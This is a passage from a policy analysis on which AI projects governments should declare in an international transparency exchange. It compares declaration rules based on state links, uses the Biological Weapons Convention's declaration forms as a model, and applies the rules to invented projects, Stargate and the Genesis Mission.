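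State ownership is not enough either. The International Law Commission treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when the state is one of them. Its commentary mentions a case in which a state-owned company seized property, but the seizure did not count as the state's act because there was no proof that the government had used its shareholding to cause it. If a state-owned laboratory stole a foreign company's model weights, lawyers would likewise ask who ordered the theft.

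This strictness makes sense for assigning blame. A state responsible for a wrongful act may owe compensation, and the injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures. It would be unfair to impose these consequences on a government for something it neither ordered nor controlled. A declaration has no such consequences and is meant to tell other governments about a project before anything has gone wrong.

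A laboratory might get 80% of its budget from a defence ministry, occupy a building on a military base and have no other customers. If its directors chose their own training runs, Article 8 probably wouldn't make the laboratory's conduct the state's. But a rival's intelligence service would want to know about this laboratory before almost any other. The state would have a hard time justifying to the rival why it left the laboratory out of its declaration, even though it could defend the omission in court.

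The Nicaragua judgment also suggests how a state can list such a project without accepting blame for it. The judges did not treat the contras' violations as American acts, but they held the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming and financing the contras. A declaration can likewise report that the government made a grant, leased land or signed a contract, without presenting the company's work as the government's own.

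Governments will probably want it written on the form that listing a project does not mean accepting responsibility for it. Under Article 11 of the Commission's articles, conduct can become a state's if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. One sentence on the form would greatly reduce the risk that, if a company's agents later broke into a foreign network, someone would cite an old declaration as an admission that the agents belonged to the state.

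Drafters should treat regional and local authorities as part of the state, as Article 4 does in the law of state responsibility. Otherwise, a government could keep a project off its list by sending the grant through a province.

### Four rules and one invented project

Suppose a company called Larkfield is spending $10 billion on a data centre and a general-purpose model well above the technical threshold. The government has given it a $500 million grant, leases it public land and owns 10% of its shares but has no seat on the board. The defence ministry has a contract with the company.

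Under a rule that counts any link, the state has to declare Larkfield, since the grant, the lease, the shares or the contract would each be enough. Article 2.a(i) takes a similar approach. The rule is easy to apply, and it is hard to evade because a government would have to cut every tie to keep the project off the list. But the government would also have to list a company whose only link was selling office software to a ministry.

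A funding rule would require a state to declare a project once public money reached a fixed share of the project's cost, say 10%. Larkfield's grant covers only 5%, so the state would not have to declare the project. But if the government bought its shares for $600 million and the company spent that money on the data centre, public money would make up 11% of the cost and the state would have to declare the project. If the defence ministry also paid $400 million in advance, the figure would be 15%.

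The total cost is just as adjustable. If Larkfield treats the first $2 billion phase as a separate project and puts the whole grant into it, the grant covers 25% of the cost. If it includes the work in a $40 billion investment plan, the same grant covers only 1.25%. All of these figures could be honest. The funding rule also doesn't count free land and data unless an official puts a price on them, and a government could avoid the rule by guaranteeing a loan instead of making a grant.

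Under a control rule, the state would declare only projects in which it held most of the votes, appointed the management or directed the work. It has none of these powers over Larkfield, so Larkfield would stay off the list. The state can threaten to withhold the next instalment of the grant, but this is influence, not control. The defence ministry may set the specification for what it is buying, but this gives it control only over that work, not over the company's main model. A government could keep a project it was more involved in off the list by buying 49% of the shares and giving its advice informally.

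A combination rule would treat some links as sufficient alone and require two of the others. Control, direction, a contract to develop a model for the government, or a special right of access or veto would each be sufficient. The state would also declare a project that had any two of the following:

- project-specific public funding of at least $100 million or 5% of the cost
- a public shareholding of at least 5%
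- land, data or computing on terms that other companies could not get
- a large government contract for finished products or services.

These figures are illustrative. Larkfield's grant and the public shareholding are enough to put it on the list, regardless of the terms of the lease and the defence contract. If the state sold its shares and charged market rent for the land, the decision would depend on the defence contract. A contract to train a military model would be enough on its own, and a large contract for finished services would be enough together with the grant. If the ministry had bought only a few software licences, the project would come off the list.

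The choice of rule matters even more when two countries organise their AI work differently. Suppose each has ten projects above the technical threshold. In the country with mostly private laboratories, the government runs and pays for one project, and companies run the other nine. Three of these companies have the same links to the government as Larkfield, four have only a small supply contract each, and two have no link at all. In the country with mostly public laboratories, ministries run and pay for six projects. Companies in which the state holds most of the votes run two more and pay for them from sales. Two private companies, each with only a small supply contract, run the remaining two.

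| Rule | Larkfield | Projects declared: mostly private laboratories | Projects declared: mostly public laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any link | Declared | 8 | 10 |
| Public money at least 10% of cost | Not declared on the grant alone; declared if share purchases count | 1, or 4 if share purchases count | 6 |
| Control only | Not declared | 1 | 8 |
| Combination of links | Declared | 4 | 8 |

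The country with mostly public laboratories would have good reason to reject the control rule. It would declare eight projects while its rival declared one, and the rival's most capable companies, some with defence contracts, would stay off the list. The funding rule creates a similar imbalance, and it also leaves out the two state-controlled companies because they fund themselves. Counting any government link produces lists of almost equal length, but half of the private-laboratory country's entries would show only that a ministry buys software.

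The combination rule still produces uneven lists, with four projects on one and eight on the other. Part of the difference exists because one government is more involved in AI, and the declarations should reflect that. The second level of duty can make up much of the rest. If all the remaining projects are above the higher threshold for private work, the country with mostly private laboratories would add short entries for six companies, and its rival would add two. Each country would then have accounted for all ten of its projects, and readers could tell which ones had a substantial government link.

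A combination rule takes longer to negotiate, and its thresholds encourage evasion. For instance, a ministry could split its funding into several $90 million grants made through different agencies, unless the rule added together all public funding over the life of the project. Companies might also turn down public money to stay off the list, fearing that foreign customers would see them as an arm of the government. They would have less reason to do so if large private projects had to be listed anyway, under a separate heading.

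## Deciding what counts as one project and who reports contractors' work

A government that has concluded it must declare some AI work still has to decide how many entries to write. Suppose a science ministry pays two laboratories to develop general-purpose AI. In one year they use three computing sites, start twelve training runs and finish four models. The ministry could honestly report this as one programme, two organisations, three sites, four models or twelve training runs.

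| Unit | Entries | What other governments learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 2 | Who is responsible and whom to call | How much of the organisation's work is AI |
| Programme | 1 | The purpose, the budget and the ministry in charge | Where the work takes place |
| Site | 3 | The location and computing capacity | What the computers are doing, and any capacity rented elsewhere |
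| Model | 4 | What the work produced | Unfinished and failed work |
| Training run | 12 | The computation used, and when | The purpose of the run, and the use of finished models |

Training runs are the least practical unit to declare. If a developer stops a run, changes the data and starts again, it can count that as one run or two. Most runs are also small experiments. A list of models, like a capability test, comes too late to cover unfinished projects. Foreign analysts can check a list of sites against satellite photographs, but one building may house several unrelated users. A programme entry gives the purpose and budget, but a government can draw the programme's boundaries wherever it likes.

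A form can combine two of these units by making the programme the main entry and attaching a sheet for each important site. States have used a form like this since the 1990s to tell one another about their research on defence against biological weapons.

### The biological defence form

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information instead, and in 1991 they added a declaration of national biological defence programmes, known as Form A, part 2. They revised the set of forms in 2011, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) lists no change to that declaration.

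The current text is in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*. A state fills in Form A, part 2 in three steps:

1. It answers yes or no to whether it has any national programme of biological defence research and development. The form gives examples of the work it means, such as detection, treatment, decontamination and studies of how microbes cause disease.
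2. If the answer is yes, it describes each programme's objectives, main activities, total funding and sources of money. It says what proportion of the funds goes to contractors and other outside facilities, and summarises what they do. It also supplies a diagram of the programme's structure that includes the facilities taking part.
3. It completes a sheet for each important facility, with the location, laboratory floor area, numbers of military and civilian staff, funding, recent publications and a short description of the work.

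A state with no programme should send a null report by ticking "nothing to declare" on the cover page. This is more useful to other governments than silence, which could mean that the state has no programme, has nobody to fill in the form or has something to hide.

The UN guide includes a completed example adapted from Germany's declaration for 2011, in which three ministries describe their own work. The defence ministry spent about €9.13 million, roughly 13% of it outside the armed forces' own institutes. The health ministry spent about €5.9 million at one centre of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, and passed less than 1% to contractors. The interior ministry spent about €5,000 on two workshops, which it reported entirely as contracted work with no facility sheet. The workshops took place at the Robert Koch Institute, whose centre the health ministry had already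 listed.

Germany attached five facility sheets. One describes the armed forces' Institute of Microbiology in Munich, which had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and 1,325 square metres of laboratories. A foreign official can learn from these pages which ministry pays for what, how large the effort is and where most of it takes place.

The timetable would be too slow for AI. States submit the form by 15 April, and it covers the previous calendar year, so a month-long training run that began in January 2027 would first appear in April 2028, more than a year after it ended. The technical conditions for AI projects would avoid this delay because they also cover plans for the coming year. An AI form should also drop the cover page's other option, "nothing new to declare", because an AI project can change substantially in a year without changing its name.

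### Facilities, shared buildings and work abroad

A state must complete a facility sheet for any site, governmental or not, that has "a substantial proportion of its resources devoted to" a biological defence programme. Neither the form nor the UN guide gives a figure for "substantial". If one government took it to mean a tenth and another took it to mean half, both would be following the rule, but only the first would list a laboratory that spent 30% of its budget on biological defence.

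The phrase also refers to the facility's resources rather than the programme's. A $40 million programme might give $20 million to a public health institute with a budget of $500 million, and $300,000 to a small company with no other customers. The institute would do half the programme's work, but the state could leave it out because that work takes up only 4% of the institute's resources. The company would do less than 1% of the work but would need a sheet, because the contract is its whole business.

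The introduction to the form uses a different test, requiring information about "defence and other governmental facilities" in which the programme "is concentrated". That wording covers the institute but not the company. An official has to choose between the two tests or apply both.

For a shared facility, the state describes only the biological defence part, so a hospital doesn't have to explain its cancer research to foreign governments. But if analysts can see a building of 10,000 square metres and the declaration covers only 600, they can't learn from it what the rest is used for.

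The form covers programmes and facilities on the state's territory or "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere", so a state cannot avoid declaring its own laboratory by building it abroad. It is less clear whether a state must declare research that it pays for in a laboratory run by another government.

Russia has proposed adding military biological activities outside a state's territory to the forms. The experts whom Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 for *BWC confidence-building measures* gave the idea limited support. Several thought the proposal was politically motivated and could cast suspicion on legitimate scientific cooperation. One would have liked the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously. States drafting an AI form would do better to decide whether it covers foreign sites before anyone has a particular rival's sites in mind.

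### How many states submit, and how fully

Until 2021, fewer than half the convention's members submitted any of the forms in a given year. Submissions have risen since then. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the 189 members the convention had in August 2025. It counts 101 for 2025 by the middle of that August.

These totals are a poor measure of how many states describe their biological defence work, because a state can submit some of the forms and leave out others. Only 31 of the 104 submissions that Shearer and colleagues count for 2023 were public.

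Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Many worried about missing or inaccurate information. Several said that states share only what they want to, since no treaty text requires them to submit anything. Governments have also deliberately left secret programmes off the forms, including US biodefence projects and South Africa's Project Coast.

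Other gaps have innocent causes. States disagree about what qualifies as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and officials may not know about all the relevant work in other ministries, universities and companies. The convention has no formal process for checking a submission or asking a state to explain a gap, and its small support unit compiles only participation statistics. The study found that people who work with the forms often cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate omission. Because it recorded opinions and did not audit the forms, it cannot show what share of the world's programmes is missing.

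Some of the questions are also out of date. Interviewees pointed out that staff numbers and laboratory space are less informative than they used to be, because researchers can now do at a small scale what once required large-scale production of dangerous microbes. An AI form that relied on headcount would have the same problem, since a small team with enough chips can train a large model.

Extra questions may lead some states to stop submitting the form, but several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had helped them understand their own country's research. A government whose ministries buy AI separately might benefit in the same way.

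### The drafts of the 1990s

During the 1990s the convention's members tried to replace this voluntary exchange with a binding protocol, which they negotiated in the BWC Ad Hoc Group. The group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) contains a proposal that each state declare all facilities taking part in its defence programmes "regardless of the form of ownership or control". Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, and almost every part of this sentence is bracketed, including "all", "national" and "biological".

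An annex to the same draft offers two ways to decide which facilities need a sheet. One repeats the "substantial proportion" test of 1991. The other covers any facility that participates in the programme and works on microbes, toxins or materials that imitate them. The second test would have brought in many more sites, including the health institute in the example above, but its sheet was much shorter. A state would have given each facility's name, location, owner and main areas of work, the agents it studied, and whether it had the highest level of containment or certain key equipment, but not its staff numbers or budget. Asking for less detail from more facilities could also suit AI, where a government might accept short entries for many contractors more easily than full entries for a few.

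By early 1999 the words on ownership had moved to the opening sentence of the proposed article on declarations, and the draft of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) no longer had brackets around them. The group made less progress on definitions. Its *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999), from that April, defines a biological defence programme as one designed to detect and assess the hostile use of biological agents and to "prevent, reduce and neutralize" its effects. Read literally, this could include a city health department's plan for responding to an anthrax attack. The whole definition was in brackets, and the negotiators had not discussed it at that session or the one before.

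A biological defence facility was to be defined as one that worked in such a programme "as its principal and/or permanent roles". The definition would include a laboratory that did a little defence work every year if read with "or", but not if read with "and".

The delegations disagreed about whether they were allowed to define the convention's central terms, such as "biological weapons". Some believed that doing so would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure, while others thought verification was impossible without definitions.

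The negotiations failed mainly for other reasons. According to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, states could not agree on export controls or on the scope of visits by inspectors, and many parts of the text were still in dispute in early 2001. In July of that year the United States rejected the chairman's compromise draft, and the negotiations ended without a protocol. The planned visits must have made the definitions harder to settle, because inspectors would have gone regularly to declared facilities, and a broader definition would have opened more facilities to them. If states list their AI projects without allowing inspections, they should therefore be able to accept broader wording, though they will also have fewer ways to check what others have written.

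### Rewriting the form for AI

An AI form could keep the three steps and replace the vague words with numbers. Each programme sheet would cover the work on one line of models (a model and the later versions built from it) under one responsible public body. A ministry with two unrelated lines above the technical threshold would fill in two sheets, even if both lines had the same programme name.

The state would also have to add up all the training it directs or pays for on the same line of models. Without this rule, a ministry could have three contractors train one model in turn, each using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each contractor would start from someone else's model and count only its own share, so none would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even though training the model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

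A site would need its own sheet if it performed at least 10% of the programme's computation, or if the programme used at least 25% of the site's computing. The first test covers large shared centres that do much of the programme's computation, and the second covers smaller sites that do little other work. The state could ignore any site that performs less than 1% of the programme's computation, to exclude server rooms. Like the funding thresholds for state links, these figures are only a starting point for negotiation.

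The following sheets are for the Calder Programme of Tavland, an invented country. They assume all chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation.

**Programme sheet**

| Question | Answer for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Responsible body | Ministry of Science, AI Office, with a telephone number |
| Purpose | A general-purpose model for government and scientific use |
| Funding | $900 million: 60% from the science ministry, 40% from the defence ministry |
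| Training computation for the model | 8 × 10^25 FLOP, including reinforcement learning |
| All computation | 1 × 10^26 FLOP, including experiments and use of the model |
| Contractors' share | 18% of funds, 25% of computation |
| Plans for 2028 | One new training run above 10^25 FLOP |

**Site sheet**

| Question | Answer for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Name and location | Orvik Computing Centre, with map coordinates |
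| Operator and other users | National Computing Service; shared with universities and the weather service |
| Capacity of the whole site | 20,000 chips, 30 megawatts |
| Used by the programme | 30% of chip time, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Programme staff on site | 140, of whom 25 are military and 30 work for contractors |

**Contractor lines**

| Contractor | Work | Share of funds | Share of computation | Site sheet |
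|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brayford Systems | Reinforcement learning, in its own data centre abroad | 15% | 25% | Yes |
| Twelve universities | Research on training methods | 3% | Less than 1% | No |

Brayford's data centre shows why the biodefence wording needs to change. Its 50,000 chips can perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. The Calder Programme uses 2.5 × 10^25 of these, or 4%, which few officials would call a substantial proportion. Tavland does not control the building and rents time in it like any other customer. Under the biodefence form, Tavland could therefore leave the data centre out, but the 10% test includes it because a quarter of the programme's computation takes place there.

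The contractor lines list computation as well as money because the two can differ widely. Brayford receives 15% of the funds but does 25% of the computing. If a contractor supplied computing below cost to win later business, the funding figure would understate its role even more.

Unlike the biodefence form, the AI form asks for a shared site's total capacity as well as the programme's share. Other governments can often estimate the total from power lines and cooling equipment, so declaring it reveals little. With both figures, they can see that the declared work uses 30% of Orvik's capacity and ask who uses the rest. Chip time is a better measure of the programme's share than floor area, because the same computers may run a weather forecast in the morning and train a model at night.

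Tavland should report Brayford's work because Tavland pays for it and can demand the figures. The country where the data centre stands may know only that a company there has a foreign customer. If that country also takes part in the exchange, it could list the site briefly and refer to Tavland's declaration, so that nobody counts the project twice. Within Tavland, the science ministry would file one sheet for both paying ministries, which avoids the kind of overlap in Germany's example.

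The ministry can't rely on Brayford to volunteer the information, so its contract should require the company to record the chips and hours it uses for the programme and report them in time for the declaration. The same clause has to bind subcontractors, because Brayford might rent half the computing from another firm whose name never appears on an invoice to the government.

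## Applying the tests to public-private ventures such as Stargate

Stargate combines private money and public help much as the invented Larkfield does, but no single company owns all of it. In January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in US computing for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) listed SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the investor MGX as the first equity funders, with SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt, which SoftBank would raise from outside lenders.

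### The company, the data centres and the models

By late 2026 Stargate was more a name for data centres that several companies were building for OpenAI than a single company. SB Energy, which SoftBank mostly owns, is developing some of them, and Oracle is responsible for others.

| Site | Developer | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Nearly complete; OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there |
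| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Fully permitted; first racks of new Nvidia chips due within weeks |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 753 megawatts under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle and partners | Buildings going up; state air permit for the power supply delayed |
| Wisconsin | Vantage, for Oracle | 902 megawatts planned; grid connection not yet approved |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8 gigawatts planned; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

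CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* gives Oracle's own account of Abilene and Shackelford County. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* and ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* describe the delays, but both relay other outlets' reporting. Analysts at the research firm Aterio think the Wisconsin site is unlikely to have full power before October 2028. A declaration should separate working capacity from planned capacity, or a rival adding up the entries will overestimate how much OpenAI can use.

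Comparing power figures also takes care, because sources count different things. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank, describes OpenAI's lease in Milam County as 1.2 gigawatts, while SoftBank lists it as 753 megawatts because it counts only the power available to the computers. Some announcements put the Ohio campus at 10 gigawatts and others at 8 for a similar reason.

Even a single site can have several owners. Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026) describes SoftBank's business model, in which the developer supplies a building with power and the tenant brings the chips. A special-purpose company borrows the money, so lenders normally have no claim on SoftBank itself. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site and OpenAI uses them. The partners reportedly argued over control before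 agreeing that SoftBank would own a Texas site while OpenAI controlled its design and leased it. 3DTested reports this second-hand, but it fits the terms Morrison Foerster describes for Milam County.

None of these landlords develops the models, so the main entry should cover OpenAI's models. Abilene needs a site sheet, and the name "Stargate" can go in a note on financing. "Stargate" would make a poor title for the entry because OpenAI did not use the name when it announced the Ohio campus in August 2026, although SoftBank is again a partner. A government that had promised to declare "Stargate" could therefore leave out the Ohio campus, the largest site.

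OpenAI's work easily passes the technical test. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have computing equal to about 5.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2028. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours, well within the test's 90-day limit. The Ohio campus has no computers yet, so it would not need a site sheet for 2026. The state would still have good reason to mention it, because foreign satellites will photograph the construction long before anyone trains a model there.

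### Federal support for the Ohio campus

Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and promised executive orders to secure energy for its data centres (Fortune, 2025). This public endorsement was neither funding nor control. The money was to come from the companies, their investors and their lenders.

The government is more involved in Ohio. SB Energy is developing the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus at and around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the United States enriched uranium for its defence during the Cold War. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) expects to use the capacity for "frontier training" as well as for its products.

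The Energy Department has confirmed that it is leasing federal land to a company affiliated with SB Energy. The department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) puts the first phase on 189 acres of the Portsmouth site. SB Energy's filing with a federal permitting body, *Portsmouth Data Center*, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI says the campus covers both private land and land the department controls. But a foreign official who read only the filing would conclude that the campus used no public land.

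The lease supplies land, which is neither funding nor control if the company pays a market rent, but the department's announcements do not give the rent. They say that SB Energy will pay for faster clean-up of the old plant and that the lease "helps fast-track development". Portsmouth was one of 16 federal sites that the department had listed for possible data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026), so other companies could have sought similar land. The lease certainly links the project to the state, but this evidence is not enough to judge how strongly.

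**Money.** SB Energy states in its filing that "federal financing is not anticipated" for the data centre, but that the US Commerce Department awarded funding to the gas-fired power station beside it under a trade agreement with Japan. Department of Energy (2026) puts the Japanese contribution at $33.3 billion. Power Magazine reported that the power station is one of the first three investments under the agreement, which together are worth $36 billion.

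An American official could argue that this money is Japan's and pays only for electricity. The argument about electricity is weak, since SB Energy describes the data centre buildings and power stations as one project. The argument that the money is Japan's is stronger, but the Commerce Department chose where it went. When one government awards money that another supplied, a drafter should count it as a link to both.

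Whether the funding passes a 10% test depends on what the campus costs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that Nvidia first considered a guarantee for the whole campus that could have reached about $250 billion. If the buildings are worth roughly that much, the Japanese money is about 12% of the total cost including the power station. Adding even $200 billion of chips reduces its share to about 7%.

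It is also unclear who will own the power station. Heatmap News' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Energy Department would build and own it on federal land, but the department's fact sheet names SB Energy as the builder. The fact sheet deserves more weight, but it does not settle who will own the station once it is running.

Local government is also offering help. The terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November would exempt each data centre building from property tax for 15 years, and the company would pay local bodies $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. A tax break written for one project should count as public funding. Its value is the tax forgone minus the payments, so an official would need an estimate of what the buildings will be worth to calculate it. The county and SB Energy have not yet signed an agreement.

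**Permits.** In June 2026 the campus joined a federal scheme that coordinates permits for large projects. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls the campus a "frontier training AI data center". SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for its private land, and wildlife officials are checking the effect on bats. Heatmap News reported that the government aimed to finish the environmental review in about seven months. Fast permits are valuable, but they don't give the government a share of the project or a say in what OpenAI trains. The scheme is open to other large projects, so these permits shouldn't count as a state link.

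**Direction and access.** The Hindustan Times article describes the commerce and energy secretaries as "deeply involved" in the project but doesn't explain what they decided. This is too vague to count as direction. The Department of Energy wrote in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that the data centre "could have dedicated support" for research on subjects including national security, which could matter more. If that possibility becomes a contract reserving computers for government use, the United States will have a right of access and the campus will need a fuller entry.

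### Public shares, requests and orders

The US government's ties to the laboratories themselves are looser, and some are known only from news reports. The government has reportedly discussed taking a 5% public stake in OpenAI, and Trump has spoken about the idea. A proposed stake provides no funding and gives the government no control, so a declaration should omit it until there is an agreement.

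The model for such a stake is the government's 9.9% holding in the chipmaker Intel, which Intel confirmed in August 2025. The government paid for it with $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it funds Intel without controlling it. If the government bought OpenAI shares on the same terms, 5% would be the smallest holding that meets the illustrative threshold in the combination rule.

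When a government converts a grant into shares, a single payment could satisfy both the funding condition and the shareholding condition of the combination rule. This problem did not arise with Larkfield. A drafter should count the money once, because the government has made only one decision to support the company.

OpenAI also reportedly delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A request that a company can refuse isn't control, but a laboratory that depends on federal land, permits and contracts may find it hard to refuse. If it always complies, the government has a veto in practice. Treating every such request as a reason to declare a project would be unwise, because companies might then avoid informal talks with officials about a dangerous model. If the project is already listed for other reasons, its entry should mention any release the company delayed at the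 government's request.

The government went further in June 2026, when it banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The ban included no funding and did not direct what Anthropic trained, so it was neither funding nor control under the control rule. But it restricted who could use a finished model, and under the combination rule that power over access is enough on its own to list the project. If the government lifts such an order, the project should stay on the list for that year, with the dates of the order.

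The White House accord of September 2026 is easier to classify because it involves neither government funding nor government control. Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed it publicly. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no legal force. A later agreement that let officials inspect unreleased models or block their release would give the government some control.

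### The result under each rule

The four rules give different answers for the Ohio campus, for OpenAI's models and for the Anthropic models whose use the government restricted.

| Rule | Ohio campus | OpenAI's models | Restricted Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any link | Declared | Declared, through government contracts | Declared |
| Public money at least 10% of cost | Declared only if the power station counts and the chips do not | Not declared | Not declared |
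| Control only | Not declared | Not declared | Not declared, because the ban limited who could use the models but did not direct the company's work |
| Combination of links | Declared if the Japanese money counts and the land came on special terms | Declared if two lesser links apply, such as a large contract and a 5% stake | Declared |

Under the combination rule, the clearest case is Anthropic, which did not take part in the Stargate announcement. This is reasonable because the order limiting access to Anthropic's models applied government power to particular models, whereas much of the government's support for Stargate consists of speeches and faster paperwork. A list based on the government's own announcements would therefore be misleading.

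The public does not have enough information to determine the Ohio result. An official with the lease could do so in an afternoon by comparing its rent with what other companies pay for similar land. Foreign readers cannot do this, so the entry should state whether the company pays a market rent, even if it leaves out the amount.

If the United States accepted the second level of duty, it would still owe a short entry in the exchange for OpenAI, as a private developer above 10^26 FLOP, even if the campus and the models did not meet the combination rule. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much detail the entry contains and which heading it appears under.

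### Which state should declare

MGX's holding in Stargate links the venture to a second government, that of the United Arab Emirates. Verdict describes MGX as Abu Dhabi's investment vehicle for AI, and a declaration should treat a regional authority as part of the state. The January 2025 announcement did not give the size of the holding, and MGX does not necessarily own part of every site. SB Energy (2026) names SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia as its investors and does not mention MGX.

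Foreign sites also involve host governments. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The UAE would be both the host and the investor's state, but the models would belong to an American company. SoftBank is also planning data centres in France, where the government has fast-tracked grid connections for two locations. These had no tenant at the end of September 2026, so France could not yet say whether they would be frontier AI sites.

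The host government, the investor's state and the developer's home state each lack some of the information that a useful declaration needs. The host government is best placed to report a building because it knows the location and power supply and can send inspectors, but it may know little about what a foreign tenant does with the computers. The investor's state knows what it owns and what rights came with the shares, though a fund with a small holding may never see a training plan. The developer's home state can legally require the company to report its training, wherever the computers are.

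The main entry should therefore come from the developer's home state, which for OpenAI is the United States. The host state should supply the site sheet, and the investor's state should add a line giving its shareholding and any special rights. All three should use the same reference number so that readers do not count the same site twice.

If the home state takes no part in the exchange, the host should make the main entry with whatever it can learn. If the host is also absent, the state with the largest investment should make it. "Home state" should mean the country from which managers direct the training. If it meant the country of registration, a company could avoid being listed by moving its registration to a country outside the exchange.

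A more serious problem is that a project can go undeclared even when every government follows the combination rule. Suppose the United States provides a project with only land, Japan provides only money, and the United Arab Emirates only holds 10% of the shares. Each government has one of the lesser links and the rule requires two, so none of them declares the project. The rule should count the links of all the participating states together. The American entry would then name the states that have them, so that readers do not mistake an American company with foreign investment for a US government project.

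### The case for and against declaring such ventures

The United States would find it hard to explain to Beijing why its list left out Stargate. When OpenAI and SoftBank announced the project, they promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the Ohio campus as a way to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". OpenAI has already trained a leading model at one Stargate site, and its Ohio campus is being built on land where the government once enriched uranium. A Chinese analyst who found no entry for Stargate might take the Ohio site for a military programme. A few lines about the lease and the tenant could help prevent that mistake.

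The companies have reasonable objections. They could lose foreign customers, and OpenAI's investors might worry about sanctions or about the company becoming a target in a conflict. A private company would bear these risks because its landlord leased some public land. The list's title therefore matters, because "national AI programmes" would mislead readers about who runs OpenAI, while "AI projects with a government link" is accurate. The entry should list each link separately and, if true, state that the company chooses its own training runs.

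Companies may also object that a declaration would expose trade secrets, but this objection is much stronger for some details than for others. SB Energy's filing gives the coordinates of the Ohio site and the name and telephone number of a contact. SiliconANGLE reports that the company's prospectus for a stock market listing describes a guarantee from Nvidia worth up to $105 billion. A declaration that repeated the location, owner, tenant and planned power would reveal almost nothing new. However, knowing the amount of computation used for an unreleased model, or the date of the next large training run, could help a competitor. The home state could report the computation as a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and give only the year of the training run.

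## Applying the tests to national laboratory programmes such as the Genesis Mission

The government's role in the Genesis Mission is clear, whereas its role in Stargate was hard to judge. President Trump launched this AI-for-science programme by executive order on 24 November 2025. The US Department of Energy leads it and relies mainly on its 17 national laboratories. Contractors run most of these laboratories, but the department funds them and sets their missions, so they would count as the state's under any of the four rules. An official filling in a declaration would still have to work out whether any of the programme is frontier AI and how many entries to write for it.

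The Genesis Mission is an umbrella programme, a government initiative that groups many separate projects, sites and partners under one name. Some existed before the mission was named, and most have little to do with the AI that worries other governments.

### The order and its first year

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's order creating the programme, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's main task is to build an American Science and Security Platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use it to train "domain-specific foundation models" (large models for one field of science) and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The computers must support "large-scale model training", and the order does not limit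 how general the models may be.

The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing and 120 days to choose the first data and models. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. He must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users and partnerships. Much of a declaration could come from the annual report, so declaring the mission would take the department little extra work.

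The department can bring in companies through cooperative research agreements and similar contracts. It has to write standard terms for sharing data and models, decide who owns inventions, and vet outside users. Those users must comply with the rules on classified information and export control.

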